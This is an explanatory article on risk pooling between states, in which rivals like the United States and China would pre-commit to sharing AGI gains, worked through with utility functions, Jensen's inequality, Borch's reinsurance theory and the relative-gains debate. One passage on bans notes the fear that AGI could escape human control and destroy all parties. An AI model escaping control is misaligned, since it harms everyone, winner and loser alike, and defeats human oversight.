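# Risk pooling between states: exchanging a chance of leading in AGI for a guaranteed share

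## The race for AGI as a lottery between states

Risk pooling between states is a proposal to divide the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Rival powers would promise one another fixed shares of those gains before they knew which of them would build AGI first, as neighbours might agree to rebuild one another's houses before any house has burned. The rivals are usually the United States and China, because they lead AI development, but the same reasoning could apply to other states, coalitions or companies.

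Both governments treat AI as a contest. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported in September that Washington and Beijing regard advances in AI as critical to their economic and military competitiveness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American models are ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how states might enter and leave such treaties, takes the lead to be around seven months, while Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. It is less clear that Beijing is racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than AGI). Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public conduct to suggest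 that it is, and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke China to start.

A lead of seven or nine months, which would matter little in most industries, could matter a great deal in AGI if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Each generation would then speed up the development of the next, and a small gap could become vast before the laggard caught up. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It is the usual basis for the claim that the first state to build AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. That claim is the main reason for states to consider pooling. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions military force as one route to such an advantage. Some analysts imagine an AI that could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable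 missile defence.

That claim is a disputed premise. The main reason to doubt it is that rivals might reduce the leader's advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Spies might also steal the technology before its owner had made much use of it.

If the premise holds, a state that races has something like a lottery ticket. It has some chance of the prize, which is whatever the winner ends up with, and some chance of the fallback, which is whatever remains to a loser. Nobody knows which it will get, because nobody knows how long the race will last, and a lead in current models can vanish if the other side steals a model, finds more chips or discovers a better method. A state can't leave the lottery by staying out of the race, since it still receives the fallback if its rival wins. One state's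 win is the other's loss, so whenever one needs compensation, the other has the means to provide it, which makes a bargain conceivable.

### What a gamble is worth

Suppose someone offers a family with $50,000 in savings a coin toss that will either double the money or wipe it out. The average payoff is $50,000, the same amount the family already has, but most families would refuse. Losing their savings would hurt them more than another $50,000 would help, because they would have no deposit for a house and nothing to fall back on in an illness. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

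Economists represent such preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that a person's or a state's choices under risk can be described as maximising the average of those numbers. For anyone who is risk-averse, the numbers rise more and more slowly as wealth grows. The function has to describe the choices correctly, but it need not correspond to a feeling.

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that its holder values exactly as much as the gamble. If the family had to take the coin toss but would trade it for any sure sum above $25,000, the toss's certainty equivalent would be $25,000. The gap between that and the average payoff of $50,000 is the most the family would pay to be rid of the risk.

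Mutual insurance relies on this gap. Suppose a hundred farmers each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a barn this year, and they agree to share the cost of rebuilding any barn that burns. In a typical year, each pays about a hundredth of the cost of a barn. None of them is richer on average, but each has swapped a small chance of ruin for a modest bill. The members carry the risk themselves, without an outside insurer. They have to sign before any fire, because afterwards the farmers with intact barns would have no selfish reason to join. The pool also wouldn't help if every barn burned at once.

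The appendix to Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, simplifies the logic to two parties, A and B, and two equally likely outcomes. In one, A holds 100 units of resources and B holds 25; in the other, the positions are reversed. Each party's utility is the square root of its resources, so 100 units give a utility of 10 and 25 units give a utility of 5.

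| | First state of the world | Second state of the world | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 units | 25 units | 7.5 |
| B alone | 25 units | 100 units | 7.5 |
| Each party after an equal split | 62.5 units | 62.5 units | 7.91 |

Without an agreement, each party has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. Their holdings always add up to 125, so they can agree in advance to take 62.5 each whatever happens. Each then has a utility of √62.5, or about 7.91, so both are better off by their own standards.

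Each party expected 62.5 units on average before the deal and is guaranteed 62.5 after it, so the split adds no resources and the whole gain comes from removing uncertainty. A party that valued resources in proportion to their amount would gain nothing, so the benefit to states depends heavily on whether they are risk-averse about wealth and power.

The gain can be measured in units by using each party's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as the lottery. A utility of 7.5 corresponds to 56.25 guaranteed units, since 7.5 squared is 56.25, so each party would accept any guaranteed amount above that. Together they need 112.5 of the 125 units to be as well off as before, and the remaining 12.5 are the surplus. An equal split of the total shares the surplus equally, but other splits would also leave both parties better off.

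Once the outcome is known, the lucky party has to hand over 37.5 units and gets nothing new in return. A court can make farmers honor such an agreement, but no court can compel great powers to do so, and whether the winner would honor it is the hardest practical question about the scheme.

### From the windfall clause to a deal between states

The idea began with companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donate a large part of any profits so extreme that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Its provisional formula works like a progressive income tax, with brackets set as shares of world output. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In a world economy of $268 trillion,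 a firm with annual profits of $5 trillion would owe about $488 billion for the year.

A firm would promise that partly because the promise costs little while the windfall is still improbable. A firm with a 1% chance of such profits has a 99% chance of owing nothing. The money was meant for humanity at large, and competing firms had no special claim on it. O'Keefe and colleagues remarked that spreading the proceeds across borders could soften international competition for the benefits of AI, but they did not develop the idea.

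*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) considers the clause from the competitors' side. A firm that does not know whether it will win has a reason to want the winner bound, because donations that every firm values to some extent narrow the gap between winning and losing. The paper describes this as risk sharing and includes it in a model of a race in which firms can cut corners on safety. In the model, firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions. The insurance is still indirect, because the losers benefit only to the extent that they value the causes that receive the money.

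MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extended risk pooling to states in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In a short passage on opportunities that exist only while nobody knows who will hold power, they suggested that the United States and China could each promise that, if it won, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argued that both could agree because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to agree. Later that year, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applied the windfall clause to rivals in a race model, where an equal split of the prize removes the motive to deploy AGI early.

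Moorhouse's paper of March 2026 developed the passage into a full argument, calculating what each side would accept and discussing how the deal might hold. Moorhouse mainly considers the wider question of whether anyone should make lasting agreements before an intelligence explosion, when waiting would bring more knowledge and time for reflection. He cautiously concludes that some are worth making, because certain deals depend on ignorance and become impossible once it ends. He guesses that, of the kinds of deal he considers, resource-sharing between major powers is the most promising but also the least tractable. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, stresses another advantage of signing early, which is that parties tend to settle on terms that benefit everyone when they do not yet know their positions and so cannot bargain from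 strength.

The standard example, also Moorhouse's, involves two great powers that each control 10 units of resources today. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will be left with 1. Both measure utility by the base-10 logarithm of resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

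On that scale winning has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, so the race has an average utility of 2. A guaranteed 100 units has the same utility, so 100 is the certainty equivalent. If the states instead agree to divide the 10,000 units equally, each is sure of 5,000, fifty times its certainty equivalent. The surplus is 9,800 units, or 98% of the total, compared with a tenth in the smaller example. The gain is much larger because the outcomes are much further apart and the logarithm curves more sharply than the square root.

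The example assumes that one side is certain to win outright, that both sides agree on the odds, that the winner keeps its word, and that AGI does not ruin them both. Each assumption is open to challenge. The example also describes resources only as "units", whereas states drafting a real treaty would have to specify whether they were dividing money, computing power, territory in space or something else.

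### Buyouts, charity and bans

People easily confuse pooling with other arrangements that move resources between rivals or make a race less intense. The numbers in the standard example help distinguish them.

One state could pay the other to stop. Unlike a pool, such a buyout requires the state being paid to give up its chance of winning, and who pays whom is fixed at the outset instead of depending on the outcome of the race. A buyout is also hard to afford. A place in the race is worth 100 units to each state, but each owns only 10 today, so a state that handed over everything it had would leave its rival with at most 20. It could offer part of the future prize instead, but the rival would have to help it win and then trust it to keep its promise.

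Charity after the race differs from pooling because the loser has no claim to a share. A victorious state might be generous, and the loser might do quite well, but the winner would decide how much to give and could change its mind. A member of a pool has a claim because it promised its rival the same share if the race went the other way. Before the race ends, a government that trusts the promise can plan around its share and perhaps race less hard, while the mere hope of a gift gives it little reason to slow down. The windfall clause falls between the two, since it binds the winner in advance but requires nothing from the people who benefit.

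An agreement not to build AGI removes both the chance of winning the race and the risk of losing it. In the standard example, a ban would leave each state with its current 10 units, which give a utility of 1. The race has an expected utility of 2, and an evenly split pool has a utility of about 3.7. Two states that believed these numbers would reject the ban and agree to the pool.

That result mostly shows that the example leaves out the usual fear of people who want a ban or a pause, which is that AGI could escape human control and destroy winner and loser alike. A pool offers no protection against this, because there would be no gains left to share. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* accordingly assumes signatories who treat the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. States with that belief could use both kinds of agreement, one to limit how AGI is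 built and the other to settle who gains if it arrives safely.

Official talks have so far focused mostly on safety. At their September summit, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would cover both "risks and benefits". Before a further summit in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would keep competing in AI while working together to reduce the risks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists two concrete items for the dialogue, shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, neither of which divides any benefits.

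## Why a certain share can be worth more than a chance at everything

A government that signed a pooling agreement would give up its chance of owning nearly everything. The case for signing rests on four premises: states are risk-averse about the resources they will control, they agree on each side's chance of winning, they could divide the prize without destroying most of it, and the winner would hand over what it had promised. In a paper for Forethought, Moorhouse states the first two premises and adds that both governments must understand that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage if they make no deal. The other two premises are only implicit in the paper's arithmetic.

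If the premises hold, a short proof shows that some deal is better for both sides than racing.

### Jensen's inequality

The proof uses a result that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen established in 1906:

u(E[R]) > E[u(R)]

Here R is the amount of resources a state ends up with, which nobody knows in advance. E[ ] means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and u is the state's utility function. The left side is the utility of receiving the average amount for certain, and the right side is the average utility of the gamble. The inequality holds whenever R is uncertain and u is strictly concave, meaning that each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before.

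To see why, write m for the average amount E[R] and draw a straight line that touches the utility curve at m. A concave curve bends away below any such line, so for every possible R

u(R) ≤ u(m) + u′(m) × (R − m),

where u′(m) is the slope of the curve at m. The two sides are equal only when R happens to be m. Now average both sides over all outcomes. The last term vanishes, because R minus its own average is zero on average, and what remains is E[u(R)] < u(m).

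Suppose the winner of a race between A and B will hold W units and the loser L, and A wins with probability p. On average A receives pW + (1 − p)L, and B receives (1 − p)W + pL. These averages add up to W + L, the total the two states will hold whoever wins, so they can guarantee each other these amounts. By Jensen's inequality, both prefer the guarantee. At even odds, each would get half of W + L.

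The proof depends on each premise. If states were indifferent to risk, the utility curve would be a straight line, the two sides of the inequality would be equal, and neither state would gain. If they disagreed about the odds, their averages might add up to more than the total available. For example, if two governments each put their own chance at 70%, each would expect roughly 7,000 of 10,000 units. A deal might still be possible, since a risk-averse state will settle for less than its average, but the proof would no longer guarantee one.

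States can guarantee each other shares only of things that can be divided. Sole command of the world's strongest military, for instance, does not split neatly in two. People often draw lots to decide who gets an indivisible thing, but that would not help here because the states are trying to avoid a lottery. They would have to give the loser something else as compensation.

Finally, the promise has to be believable, or the "guaranteed" share is another gamble. But Forethought points out that if a deal's terms are attractive enough, parties can accept some chance that it will fail.

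### The standard example at even odds

Jensen's inequality shows that a gain exists but not how large it is, which depends on the stakes and the utility function. The gain is large in the standard example, where the prize is 10,000 units, the fallback is 1 and utility is logarithmic. The race is worth as much to each state as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split gives each 5,000.

Each state would rather accept any share above 100 of the 10,000 units than race, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to bargain over.

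Those figures imply that either government in the example should give up an even chance of everything for a guaranteed 101 units, just over 1% of the prize. Anyone who finds that implausible is doubting the assumption that utility is logarithmic.

Without a deal, the two states would hold 10,001 units between them, including the loser's single unit, but the deal divides only 10,000. Each state's share is therefore half a unit below its average from racing. A state with logarithmic utility would still accept the deal, but a perfectly risk-neutral one, which cares only about the average, would reject it.

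### How much depends on the curve and on the fallback

The table shows the same calculation for four utility functions, first with the standard fallback of 1 unit and then with a much milder fallback of 1,000 units. The odds are even in every case, and r stands for resources.

| Utility function | Certainty equivalent, fallback of 1 | Certainty equivalent, fallback of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r (risk-neutral) | about 5,000 | 5,500 |
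| Square root of r | 2,550 | 4,331 |
| Logarithm of r | 100 | 3,162 |
| Minus one over r | 2 | 1,818 |
| *Guaranteed even share, for comparison* | *5,000* | *5,500* |

The stakes and odds are the same throughout the first column, but the sure amount that a state would accept instead of racing falls from about 5,000 units to 2. With square-root utility, winning is worth 100 and losing 1, for an average of 50.5, so a state would accept a sure 50.5 squared, or about 2,550 units. An even split gives each state nearly twice that. The combined surplus is about 4,900 units, half the surplus under logarithmic utility.

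The last function, minus one over resources, describes extreme caution. Losing has a utility of −1 and winning a utility of −0.0001, which is so close to the upper limit of zero that a larger prize could hardly improve on it. Even with an infinite prize, the state would value the race only as much as a guaranteed 2 units, because it would still have an even chance of ending up with 1.

The 98% surplus comes mostly from assuming logarithmic utility. The surplus also measures how much of the prize could be lost in dividing it before pooling stopped being worthwhile. For two states with logarithmic utility, that limit is 98%. With square-root utility it would be 49%, and two risk-neutral states would accept no loss.

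As a middle choice, the logarithm looks too bold for private individuals. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) collects estimates of people's risk tolerance, which is roughly the sum at which a person is indifferent between refusing and accepting an even chance of winning that sum or losing half of it. Someone with logarithmic utility has a risk tolerance equal to their entire wealth, so they would be just willing to accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves it. For someone whose utility is minus one over wealth, the figure is half their wealth. In a large survey that asked Americans aged 51 to 61 about hypothetical gambles over their income, the median risk tolerance was only 14% of wealth, and nine in ten people were at or below 53%, so most were at least about as cautious as the last function in the table.

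If governments were as risk-averse about power as those respondents were about income, the standard example would understate the case for pooling. But the respondents were people approaching retirement, and we can't infer from their answers whether states are risk-averse at all.

The second column instead changes the fallback, leaving the loser with 1,000 units. The two states then hold 11,000 between them, and an even share is 5,500. The race is now worth 3,162 units to a state with logarithmic utility, so pooling multiplies the value of its position by about 1.7, compared with fifty in the standard example. The surplus drops to 43% of the total. Pooling gains less here because logarithmic utility depends on ratios, and the winner now ends up ten times as rich as the loser instead of ten thousand times.

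Which fallback is more realistic depends on what the winner would do. Both states start with 10 units, so a fallback of 1 means that the loser loses nine-tenths of what it has today. A fallback of 1,000 means that it becomes a hundred times richer, perhaps because the winner sells it cheap AI and otherwise leaves it alone. People who expect the second outcome can accept the whole argument and still think the deal is hardly worth negotiating.

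### Ten states in the race

Racing becomes less attractive as more states compete, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Suppose ten states each have a 10% chance of getting 10,000 units and a 90% chance of getting 1 unit. With logarithmic utility (base 10), the average utility is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4, so the race is worth as much to each state as a guaranteed 2.5 units or so (10^0.4). With square-root utility, the average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, which is equivalent to a guaranteed 119 units or so (10.9²). An equal share would be about 1,000 units, roughly 400 times the value of the race in the logarithmic case and eight times in the square-root case.

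The advantage of sharing is much larger here than with two states, where square-root utility made an even split worth only about twice as much as racing. The equal share still matches the average payoff from racing, so the advantage is larger only because the lottery is riskier, with a nine in ten chance of defeat.

Adding contestants can also make states prefer a ban on AGI to a race. Suppose each of the ten states has 10 units today, as in the standard example, and has logarithmic utility. A race worth 2.5 units to each would be worse than the present, so all ten would prefer that nobody built AGI, whereas two such states would prefer to race. The ten would still like the pool best, at least if everyone joined and the odds really were equal.

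### What an efficient deal looks like

An even split beats the race, but so would many other agreements, such as one that let the winner keep 7,000 units and pay the loser 3,000. The economics of insurance offers a way to choose between them. Karl Borch, in *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties* (1960), imagined two insurance companies that are free to divide their combined claims in any way they like. A treaty between them is efficient if no other treaty would make one company better off without making the other worse off. Borch proved that an efficient treaty has to satisfy a simple condition, which for two states is

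u′_B(b) = k × u′_A(a).

Here a and b are what A and B end up with in a given outcome. Each u′ is a marginal utility, the extra utility a state would get from one more unit, and k is a positive number that has to be the same in every outcome.

In the standard example, if A wins and there is no deal, another unit is worth ten thousand times as much to B as to A, because B has only one. If B wins, the reverse is true. So A can promise B a unit if A wins, in return for a unit if B wins. Each state gives up a unit when it would barely miss it, and is equally likely to receive one when it badly needs it. Both can gain from more of these trades until the ratio between their marginal utilities is the same whoever wins.

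The total in the race is also the same whoever wins, so only one division can match any given value of k. Raising A's share would lower its marginal utility and raise B's, which would change the ratio. Each state must therefore receive the same amount in both outcomes, so an efficient deal removes all the risk. A bonus for the winner would be wasteful because, for a state with logarithmic utility, a split of 7,000 and 3,000 has a certainty equivalent of about 4,580 units, against 5,000 for an even split. A bonus might still be useful for other reasons, such as making the winner more willing to hand over the other state's share.

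The condition contains the utility functions but no probabilities, which Borch found remarkable. The probabilities matter only in choosing k, which sets how good the terms are for each side. Efficiency alone does not determine k, so Borch turned to the mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule, under which the parties choose the treaty that maximises the product of their gains in utility. Two identical states would split the prize evenly. If A had square-root utility and B logarithmic utility, the rule would give A about 7,800 of the 10,000 units, even though each had the same chance of winning. B would get less because it has more to fear from a breakdown in the talks.

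In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, Borch (1962) extended the analysis to many parties and found that a market in which every participant takes the price of risk as given would usually share risk inefficiently. Only negotiation could correct this. States planning a pool could not buy their shares at a market price anyway, but the result suggests that they would need to bargain even if they could.

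### Who should carry the risk that remains

Pooling can remove the risk of losing the race, but not the uncertainty about how much AGI will be worth. In an efficient arrangement, each member's amount depends only on the total value, so all members gain when it rises and lose when it falls. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) presents this "mutuality principle" as a main message of risk-sharing theory.

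However, members need not share gains and losses equally. A modest gamble is worth less to its holder than a guaranteed payment equal to its average payoff. The difference is approximately the payoff's variance (its average squared distance from the mean) divided by twice the holder's risk tolerance. Suppose a joint venture's payoff has a variance of 96,000, so it typically strays about 310 units from its average. One partner has a risk tolerance of 1,000 units and the other has a risk tolerance of 3,000.

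| Division of the venture | Cost to the cautious partner | Cost to the bolder partner | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| A quarter to the cautious partner, three quarters to the bolder | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Moving risk from the cautious partner to the bolder one leaves the cautious partner 9 units better off and the bolder one 5 units worse off, so both gain if the cautious partner pays the bolder one between 5 and 9 units. The less risk-averse party should therefore carry more of the risk and be paid for doing so, as an insurance company is when it covers a household.

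The best shares in this example are proportional to risk tolerance. Smith applies the same rule to three shareholders with risk tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million, who should hold 24%, 40% and 36% of a small gamble. For an even chance of $5 million or nothing, the best shares shift to about 23%, 40% and 37%, because a large gamble changes the shareholders' wealth enough to change their risk tolerance. The rule is exact for gambles of any size if each member's risk tolerance stays constant as wealth changes, a special case for which Smith cites the economist Robert Wilson.

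Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) defines a syndicate as a group whose members make a common decision under uncertainty and jointly receive a payoff to divide. States that pooled their gains and had to agree on how quickly to build AGI would fit this definition. Wilson asked when such a group would choose as if it were one person, with a single utility function and a single set of beliefs.

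If the members agree about the probabilities and divide the payoff efficiently, the group does behave in this way. Borch (1985) proves in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* that the group's risk tolerance is then the sum of its members' tolerances. The two partners above can bear the venture together at a cost of 12 units, compared with 48 for the cautious partner alone and 16 for the bolder one alone. A pool of states could therefore sensibly make investments that each member would refuse on its own, though this doesn't apply to a disaster that leaves nothing to divide.

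A group that shares risk cannot always act as one person when its members disagree about the odds. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, give the example of two people with logarithmic utility and different beliefs. The pair can still act as one person whose beliefs are the average of theirs, but each takes a larger share in the outcomes they consider more likely. If one of them has square-root utility instead, the pair no longer behaves like any single person. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, show that a group with differing beliefs can act as one if every member's share rises in a straight line with the total. They also show that this condition is not always necessary, correcting Wilson's earlier conclusion that it was.

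### Annie insures Bob

In the extreme case, one partner doesn't mind risk at all. Forethought illustrates this with two people, Annie and Bob, who will each get half of a prize that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Annie is risk-neutral, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Each half averages 55 units, but Bob would trade his for any guaranteed amount above 31.6.

Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the prize is large, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if it is small.

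| | Large prize | Small prize | Value to the holder, in certain units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without a deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Bob without a deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Bob's average falls from 55 units to 44. The 11 units he gives up serve as his insurance premium, and Annie is better off by that amount. Bob is better off too, because his position is now worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units.

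By Borch's reasoning, Annie should go further and carry all the risk, because she is risk-neutral and bearing it makes her no worse off. She can't do that here, because Bob would only be interested in a full guarantee of more than 31.6 units, and the small prize is only 20. The best she can do is give him all 20 in that case. If she then gave him 63 units of the large prize instead of 70, he would be exactly as well off as under the original deal, and her average would rise from 66 to 68.5.

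If both states have logarithmic utility, a treaty that gives each a fixed percentage of whatever AGI yields satisfies Borch's condition. If their attitudes to risk differ, fixed percentages are inefficient. Suppose A has square-root utility and B has logarithmic utility. An efficient treaty that splits a total of 10,000 units evenly would give B about 98% of a total of 100 units but only about 7% of a total of a million. B would be protected against a disappointing outcome, and A would accept that risk in exchange for most of a vast success.

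To draft such terms, negotiators would need to know each government's utility function, or something close to it. Borch wrote in 1960 that very little was known about the objectives even of insurance companies, and he suspected that some of their policy statements would prove inconsistent if anyone spelled them out in full.

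## Whether states are risk-averse about wealth and power

Nobody has measured a government's utility function, and the logarithm in the standard example is an assumption. But whether a state gains from pooling doesn't depend on the whole curve. If losing the race is worth 0 to a state and winning it is worth 1, then racing at even odds is worth ½, and the state gains from an even split if half the prize is worth more than ½ to it. With logarithmic utility, half the prize is worth about 0.92.

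This test is narrower than asking whether states are "risk-averse", a term that is hard to define precisely. Economists define risk aversion using a gamble's average payoff, so the payoffs must be in units that can be averaged. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that most foreign-policy decisions have no such units. Money and territory do, but nobody can say whether the difference between losing a war and keeping the peace is as large as the difference between peace and victory.

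Whether a state counts as risk-averse can also depend on the units used to measure outcomes. In one of O'Neill's examples, the same choices make an investor risk-seeking about the interest rate on a ten-year investment and, at rates above about 6%, risk-averse about the money it pays out. A government could likewise be risk-averse about computing power and risk-seeking about the military strength it provides. Negotiators would therefore have to ask whether the government prefers a specific share of specific assets to racing for the lead in AGI.

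O'Neill also develops a definition of risk aversion that needs no units. Suppose a state wants two things from AGI, new wealth and safety from its rival. One lottery gives it an equal chance of both or neither. Another gives it exactly one, chosen by a coin toss. Each lottery offers a one-half chance of each benefit, but only the first can leave the state with both or with nothing. A state that prefers the second is risk-averse by this definition. Racing for a decisive strategic advantage looks more like the first lottery.

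### Wealth, security and rank

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of a moratorium on superintelligence, treats survival, prosperity and position among other states as a state's main interests. These interests have different implications for pooling.

Risk aversion is most plausible for prosperity. A government that suddenly became rich would probably pay for the most urgent things first, so each additional dollar would buy something less important. This holds even in a country with a large population. Spreading a loss over many people makes it negligible only if the loss is small relative to the country's wealth, and the stakes here are many times that wealth. If all citizens have logarithmic utility and equal shares of the national total, each faces the same ratio between winning and losing as the country does, and would want the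 same deal. AGI might weaken the argument by giving rich states new things to buy, such as much longer lives or settlements in space.

Security works differently because it can have a threshold. Suppose a state wants only enough power to deter attack, which takes at least a third of its rival's resources. In the standard example, it would be safe only if it won the race. In a pool of 10,000 units, it would be safe with 2,500, because its rival would then have 7,500. Two such states would gain from any split that gave each at least 2,500 units, because each would be certain of safety instead of having an even chance of it.

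Some states' utility jumps when they have enough resources to be safe and is roughly flat on either side of that point. These states are not risk-averse in the economist's sense, but pooling suits them very well because a guaranteed share can keep each of them safe. Pooling would fail if attack became much easier than defence. For example, if each state needed twice its rival's resources to be safe, no split could protect both.

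If a state values only supremacy, and supremacy means the power to impose its will on everyone, half the prize is worth 0 to it and the race is worth ½. A state that only wants to be ahead could accept a division. It could take 7,500 units and leave 2,500 to a rival that wanted only security, and both would be sure of getting what they wanted. But no treaty could satisfy both states if each insisted on being ahead.

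Finally, suppose two states care solely about relative power, so that one always loses exactly as much utility as the other gains. On the scale from 0 to 1, their utilities add up to 1 in every outcome. If A wins the race with probability p, then

Race: E[u_A] + E[u_B] = p × (1 + 0) + (1 − p) × (0 + 1) = 1

Any split: u_A + u_B = 1

Suppose states A and B each care only about how far ahead of the other they are. Any split that makes A better off than racing must then make B worse off by the same amount, so no split can be better than racing for both, whatever the odds. The two states would not even share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe that ruined them equally. Few governments are likely to care only about their relative position.

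A more realistic government wants more resources for itself and, to some degree, fewer for its rival. Suppose each state's utility is the logarithm of its own resources minus a fraction θ of the logarithm of its rival's. In the standard example, racing then gives each state an average utility of ½ × 4 − ½ × 4θ, or 2 − 2θ. A state accepts a guaranteed s of the 10,000 units if log s − θ log(10,000 − s) is at least 2 − 2θ.

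| Weight on the rival's resources (θ) | Smallest share a state accepts | Shares that both states accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 units | 100 to 9,900 |
| 0.5 | about 950 units | 950 to 9,050 |
| 0.9 | about 3,990 units | 3,990 to 6,010 |
| 1 | 5,000 units | 5,000 only, with no gain to either |

Rivalry therefore rules out a deal only when it is nearly total. A state that minds its rival's success half as much as it enjoys its own would still accept less than a tenth of the prize. But strong rivalry forces the shares toward equality, which leaves little room to give a larger share to the state that is ahead.

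### The debate over relative gains

International relations scholars have argued for decades, in other terms, about how large θ is. Realists such as Joseph Grieco hold that states often refuse deals that would benefit them for fear that their partners will benefit more. Their opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, think states care mainly about their own gains and so have more room to cooperate.

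*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post, objects that gains from dividing a fixed good are always relative, since more for one side is less for the other. This is true of the shares in a pool, where a larger American share would mean a smaller Chinese one, and the two governments would bargain over the split as rivals. Both would still gain from pooling because it would remove the risk of defeat.

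Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) attributes states' concern for relative gains to their circumstances rather than their preferences. States in its model want only to do well for themselves, but a partner's larger gain endangers them if the partner can use it to attack successfully. When an attacker would lose more from war than it gained, the danger fades and cooperation becomes possible.

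If Powell is right, the drafters of a treaty between two states could lower θ by ensuring that neither side could use its share to seize the other's, perhaps by protecting each side's ability to retaliate. The states could then treat their shares as wealth. Grieco doubted that this would be enough. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, he called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. On his view, a two-state pool would need nearly equal shares and might fail even then.

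In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) found that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less so when there are more competitors. The ten-state race from the previous section can illustrate why. Suppose each state cares only about its score, which is the logarithm of its resources minus the average logarithm for the other nine. A pool of all ten cannot benefit everyone, because the scores still sum to zero. But if two states agree to split the prize whenever either wins, each raises its average score from 0 to about 0.30, while each of the eight outsiders drops to about −0.08.

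Even purely competitive states can therefore have a reason to pool, as long as other states remain outside the pool for them to get ahead of. But they would tend to form rival blocs, and the states left out would have reason to form their own. A universal pool would need members that care about something besides rank.

Critics dispute how far Snidal's result extends. Grieco said that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions. More members can also make it harder to find terms that everyone accepts. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, shows that in a bargaining game with three players, war can break out even when everyone is fully informed and can keep promises. Under the same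 conditions, two players always have some agreement that both prefer to war, but adding a third player can remove that guarantee.

The United States and China are a difficult case for Snidal's argument, because each has one main rival in AI. Konrad and Morath (2015) found a similar problem in an evolutionary model of small groups, such as the countries of one region, where success depends on outdoing the others. The attitudes to conflict that survived led players to reject a wider range of peaceful divisions than they would from self-interest alone. It's unclear how well this describes modern governments, since they are rarely eliminated for being too accommodating.

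### How leaders take risks

Governments also consist of people, who tend to be cautious about gains but to gamble when they face losses, according to the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Someone might take a sure $500 over an even chance of winning $1,000, yet prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. Kahneman and Tversky found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position. People also give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

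This could help or harm a pool, depending on what each government regards as its starting point. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments that the felt size of a gain or loss grows roughly as its amount raised to the power 0.88, and that losses count about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. The results below use these figures for the standard example and leave out the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.

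| What the two states take as their reference points | Smallest shares they accept | Total needed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both start from their present 10 units | 4,530 and 4,530 | 9,060 |
| One starts from 10 units, the other already counts on winning | 4,530 and 5,450 | 9,980 |
| Both already count on winning | 5,450 and 5,450 | 10,900 |

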